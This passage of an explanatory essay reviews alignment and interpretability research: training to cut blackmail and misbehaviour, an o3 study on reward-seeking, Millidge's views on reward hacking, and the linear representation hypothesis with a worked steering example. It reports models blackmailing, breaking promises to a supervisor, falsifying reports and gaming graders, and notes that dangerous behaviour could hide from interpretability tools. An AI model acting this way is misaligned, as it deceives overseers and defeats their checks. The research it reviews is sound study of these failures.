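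Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations reduced its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

A less similar dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice, worked better still. Training on 3 million tokens of it matched the improvement from about 85 million tokens of the earlier dilemmas, and the resulting model did better on a broader test of alignment. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal, as misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave).

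This is encouraging for Millidge, who had suggested that explaining a reward in words would help a model attach it to the right concept. The small amount of training data also suggests that the model drew on concepts it already had, although the experiment didn't test this directly.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, which cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. But the models described their beliefs differently depending on whether they were asked what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in a dilemma had another name, so its good behaviour was partly tied to a particular character.

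OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Researchers trained one version of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well, a second on the same number about AIs choosing badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without safety training.

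On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions ranked as expected. In more varied conversations, the versions trained on good and bad examples did about equally well, and both matched or beat the version trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, the three versions did not differ significantly overall.

The researchers suggest that both sets of documents may have helped the models learn better behaviour later by making alignment failures more salient. That would fit Millidge's distinction between having a concept and valuing it, because a story about a deceptive AI can teach what deception is as well as a story about an honest one can.

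The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Kutasov and colleagues used richer explanations of Claude's character, then reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI followed its documents with capabilities training. Good values may last better when later rewards support them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of what motivates a model. Normally, a model that seeks a high score from its grader (the automated process that scores it) behaves just like one that pursues what its developers intend, because the grader mostly rewards what they intend. To separate the two, the researchers wrote thousands of fake articles, memos and other documents. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants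 honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences are swapped.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and faced a coding task that tempted it to break the promise. The researchers compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
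|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Reinforcement learning had made the model much more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a test that tempted it to falsify reports. In 14 coding tests, the late version also sided with the grader more often on trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, although the trend was weak in some tests. In one selected transcript, the model recalled that leadership regarded any broken commitment as a serious failure, but broke its promise because it expected the grader to check only whether the code worked.

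This is a clear case of a model representing a value without acting on it. Højmark and colleagues also describe the user, the developer and the grader as natural abstractions, which are very useful for any capable model to represent. If they are right, scale improves a model's concept of its grader along with its concept of honesty, and reinforcement learning may train the model to act on its concept of the grader instead. Millidge hoped that models would get easier to steer with scale, but he overlooked this possibility.

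### Whether Millidge has changed his mind

Millidge began writing about this danger in 2025. That April, he posted "Preliminary Thoughts on Reward Hacking" on *Beren's Blog* in response to reports that leading models were cheating on coding tasks. He contrasted these models with the "easy-to-align pretraining-only models" of previous years.

The next month, in *Should We Be Behaviourist About AIs Values* (2025), he questions the intuition that an AI trained by reinforcement learning can't "truly care" about our values. He suspects people feel this way because they mostly understand how the machine works but can't see how their own caring works. He suggests moving a little towards behaviourism and studying how each part of a system's rewards and values operates.

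That is a reasonable answer to the claim that an AI's values must be fake because they came from training. But watching a model in ordinary situations isn't enough to learn its values. Højmark and colleagues still relied on behaviour, but they could tell honesty from pleasing the grader only after they changed what the model believed.

By August 2026, Millidge was more worried. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), he writes that reward hacking has become substantially worse and more sophisticated with scale, as he had predicted. He calls some recent events "egregious misalignment", including a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. He has not withdrawn his claim that models learn human value concepts, and he had already called steering the most uncertain part of alignment in his 2023 essay. But reward hacking that worsens with scale is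 hard to reconcile with the optimism of his 2024 essay, since larger models should also understand human values better.

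## What shared concepts would give interpretability

A model whose goal is to be honest and one whose goal is to please its grader usually behave alike, so they are hard to tell apart from the outside. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, might distinguish them. If networks use roughly our concepts, researchers can search a model for "honesty" or "the grader" without first having to decipher a set of unfamiliar concepts.

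In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a game that Olah's interpretability team at OpenAI used to measure its progress. One researcher secretly alters an image classifier so that, for example, it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher has to find the alteration by looking inside the network, without seeing its mistakes. This is much easier because the second researcher already knows what dogs, cats and rifles are.

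Interpretability needs a readable encoding as well as shared concepts. A network could have a concept of honesty very like ours but encode it in a pattern that nobody can find. It could also have a concept that no human has, encoded in a pattern that is easy to find. Wentworth's hypothesis is about which concepts minds share, not how they encode them.

### Millidge's case for a readable encoding

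In *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, posted in April 2023, Millidge argues that networks encode concepts in a readable form. He thinks they mostly use linear representations, in which each concept corresponds to a direction in latent space. An activation (a point in that space) further along the direction contains more of the concept. He calls the idea "pretty speculative". In the comments, he guesses that networks are about 90% linear in this sense, but says the number is completely uncalibrated.

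Millidge pictures one nonlinear function that turns the input into a point in latent space and another that turns that point into an output. Simple arithmetic works within the latent space. He does not mean that the whole network is linear, since it would then use more computation than necessary to do linear regression.

Millidge lists about fifteen pieces of evidence, most of them in a single line. Some concern activations:

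- Image generators trained on faces have directions for features such as sunglasses and long hair, and moving along one changes the picture accordingly.
- Linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of a network's activity, can read off many concepts. Colin Burns found a way to do this for truth without labelled examples.
- Erasing a few directions often removes a concept.

Other evidence concerns a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, users of the image generator Stable Diffusion average the weights of different models and get a model that works. This evidence is less direct, because two networks might combine well for reasons unrelated to how either one stores a concept.

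If Millidge is right, people could amplify a concept, remove it or mix it with another. They could also measure it while the model runs, which might make an internal lie detector possible. He thinks most alignment researchers treat networks as an enemy to contain, and that they should instead exploit convenient properties such as shared concepts.

Networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap, which is known as superposition. Millidge regards this as the main remaining obstacle to a full mechanistic account of a network, though not to finding a direction and using it. He is more worried that people may only be able to recognise linear features, in which case researchers would keep finding those and miss everything else. If developers trained models to look good to interpretability tools, dangerous behaviour might move into nonlinear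 representations that the tools can't detect.

### The link to natural abstraction

Millidge ties linearity to natural abstraction only briefly. The first of his six possible explanations for linearity is that most abstractions are "naturally linear and compositional in some sense (why?)". The others include a bias towards simple solutions in training, the usefulness of linear representations for generalising, and network designs that are already close to linear.

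A commenter working on natural abstractions partly answered his "why?" by pointing out that many natural summaries add up across the parts of a system. For example, the energy of two boxes of gas is roughly the energy of one plus the energy of the other. Something similar follows from the mediation condition for natural latents, because when probabilities multiply, their logarithms add.

The commenter said the approximation was very loose and the maths was "not yet ready for prime time". Millidge liked the intuition. But the intuition is mainly an argument that certain quantities in the world are additive, and a network could still encode such a quantity along a curve.

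### A worked example

Suppose a network represents each statement with three numbers, where a real model would use thousands. Two true statements produce the activations (2, 1, 3) and (4, 1, 1), which average (3, 1, 2). Two false ones produce (0, −1, 2) and (2, −1, 0), which average (1, −1, 1). The difference between the averages is the truth direction:

d = (3, 1, 2) − (1, −1, 1) = (2, 2, 1).

We can measure truth in a new activation by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in d and adding the results. The activation (1, 2, 3) scores 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The true average scores 10 and the false average scores 1, so the model seems to represent this statement as true. If the model's reply to a user then described the statement as false, a lie detector could flag the mismatch.

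To strengthen the concept, add d to the activation. This gives (3, 4, 4), which scores 18. Researchers call this steering.

To remove the concept, subtract the part of the activation that lies along d. The size of that part is the activation's score divided by d's own score, which is also 9:

(1, 2, 3) − (9/9) × (2, 2, 1) = (−1, 0, 2).

The new activation scores −2 + 0 + 2 = 0. Any activation scores 0 after this treatment, so d no longer separates true statements from false ones. But other traces of the concept may survive. Another commenter pointed Millidge to work on concept erasure that found that concepts also have nonlinear components.

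### How far the linear picture holds

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adopt a distinction from Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind in 2024. The weak hypothesis is that networks represent some features as directions, and the strong one is that they represent all features this way. Many examples support the weak version. For instance, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and amplifying it steered the model's answers towards the bridge.

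The strong version is false, at least if a direction means a single straight line. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some place numbers on a spiral. Networks can also learn relations that they don't store linearly. Lee and colleagues describe work in which a simple linear rule mapped a model's representation of a country to its capital, but no such rule mapped a company to its chief executive, although the model had learned both relations well. Later work found that linear relations tend to appear when the two items often occur together in the training data.

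A network can use a concept that is easy for people to understand but slightly different from the one researchers expect. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces were right only 62–75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% after researchers guessed that the network represented "my pieces" and "your pieces" instead, and probed for those.

Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes as expected. *Representations in Motion* (2026) also reviews earlier work in which directions don't always carry over to different phrasings and can change dramatically during a conversation. A lie detector fitted to short factual statements might therefore fail in a long negotiation.

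Smith accepts the weak linear hypothesis but mainly criticizes a more ambitious view, which he calls the strong feature hypothesis. On this view, each direction also has a meaning that people can understand on its own. If this were true, researchers could list all of a model's features and check whether any were dangerous. Smith doubts that such a list would be complete or would explain the model.

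One of his objections also bears on natural abstraction. He doubts that the world divides into simple concepts, and asks whether "dog" is one or a compound of all the breeds. Wentworth's hypothesis requires only a roughly discrete pool of concepts, which could contain both "dog" and "greyhound". But researchers who search a network for directions still have to choose a level of detail. If the network stores three colours and three shapes as six features, a tool with room for nine directions may instead find one for each combination, such as "red square".

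He also points out that some parts of a computation have no meaning outside it, like the counter in a program that repeats a step ten times. The reason for a program's behaviour may also not be stored anywhere in it. For example, a chess program may choose a move because it did well in a search 200 moves deep. Animals similarly behave in ways that spread their genes without representing this as a goal. This is perhaps the most serious problem for safety, because a model could systematically mislead people without having a "deception" direction, so failing to find one would not show that the model is honest.

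Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) shows what can go wrong when researchers assume that a concept is a straight line. Goodfire trained a small model to predict the next image of a simulated car in a valley. The model's representations of the car's position formed a curve, with neighbouring positions next to each other. Moving an activation along the curve moved the predicted car smoothly up and down the hill, but moving it in a straight line between two positions garbled the image or made the car jump elsewhere.

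Months arranged in a circle have the same problem. January and July are on opposite sides, so the point halfway between them is the centre of the circle, which represents no month.

Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, can also break up a curve. They split activations into many directions, with only a few active at once, and they divided one curve of words that rhyme with "-ore" into more than twenty features. The features' labels included words beginning with "Port" and legal terms such as "Petitioner", but none mentioned rhyme.

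Goodfire still calls linear methods "surprisingly powerful", and its results count much more against Millidge's view of how models encode concepts than against the idea that models and humans share them. The position of a car and the cycle of months are ordinary human concepts, and Goodfire attributes the shapes of their representations to the structure of the world as reflected in the training data.

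### How linear directions form

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) studies when a concept gets a consistent direction. Suppose statements about geography give the truth direction (2, 2, 1), as above, and statements about arithmetic give (1, 2, 2). The cosine similarity of these directions is 8/9, or about 0.89, where 1 means they are parallel. The higher the similarity, the better a probe trained on geography will work on arithmetic.

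For a simple linear network that learns two yes-or-no concepts, Yang and colleagues worked out where this similarity ends up after long training:

similarity = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

Here νₓ measures how much a concept's effect on the inputs depends on context, relative to its consistent effect, and ν_y measures the same for the outputs that the network learns to produce. If both are 0.25, the final similarity is 0.75/1.25, or 0.6. If either is zero, the directions become parallel.

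This partly answers Millidge's "why?", since the structure of the data helps determine whether a concept becomes linear. The network also matters. In the theory, greater depth makes directions more consistent when the outputs are more consistent than the inputs, and small starting weights can keep the directions almost parallel for a very long time. Two networks could therefore learn the same concept from the same data, yet the concept could be easier to read in one than in the other.

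Yang and colleagues also proved that two common kinds of nonlinearity generally make directions less consistent. They tested this on Gemma 4, an open language model, by switching off the nonlinearity just before the activations they measured. Directions became more consistent for all 18 bilingual concepts they tried, such as the step from an English word to its Spanish equivalent, but probes improved by only about one percentage point on average. The exact theory relies on strong simplifying assumptions and is hard to extend to deep nonlinear networks, although experiments with image classifiers agreed with its main predictions.

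### Concepts beyond human ability

A perfectly readable encoding would be of limited use if we couldn't understand the model's concepts. Millidge left open whether a strong superintelligence would have such concepts. If it did, he worried that training methods that work up to or slightly above human level might collapse, attaching rewards poorly to the alien concepts and failing in ways that would seem inexplicable to us.

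Hubinger reports a similar view from Olah, who drew a graph of how interpretability might change as models improve. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat better ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. Interpretability then rises again as the concepts become clearer. Olah expected it to fall after about human level, as models moved to concepts that are still crisp but increasingly alien.

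Olah had some evidence for the rise, having found that InceptionV1, an image classifier, was easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. The fall was a conjecture, and Hubinger himself suspected that it was an artefact of assuming an unaided human overseer. If AI systems helped the overseer, interpretability might level off or keep rising.

In a forum comment, Wentworth expected that humans could use even most unfamiliar AI concepts, at least until systems had enough hardware to handle abstractions that don't fit in a human brain. Teaching quantum mechanics to someone from 1800 would be hard, but not impossible. However, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* predicts that if natural abstraction fails, interpretability would give only weak correlations that generalise badly, and AI concepts would get stranger as systems became more powerful.

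Goodfire reports that it discovered a previously unknown class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease as a clean curve inside a model trained on epigenomic data, which record chemical marks that affect how genes work. Olah had hoped people would use networks as microscopes in this way, learning about the world by looking inside them.

The discovery shows that a concept can be new to humans and still understandable once someone finds it. But the model specialised in one kind of data and was far from the general superintelligence that worried Millidge. His point about linear features also applies, because researchers can report only the patterns they recognise.
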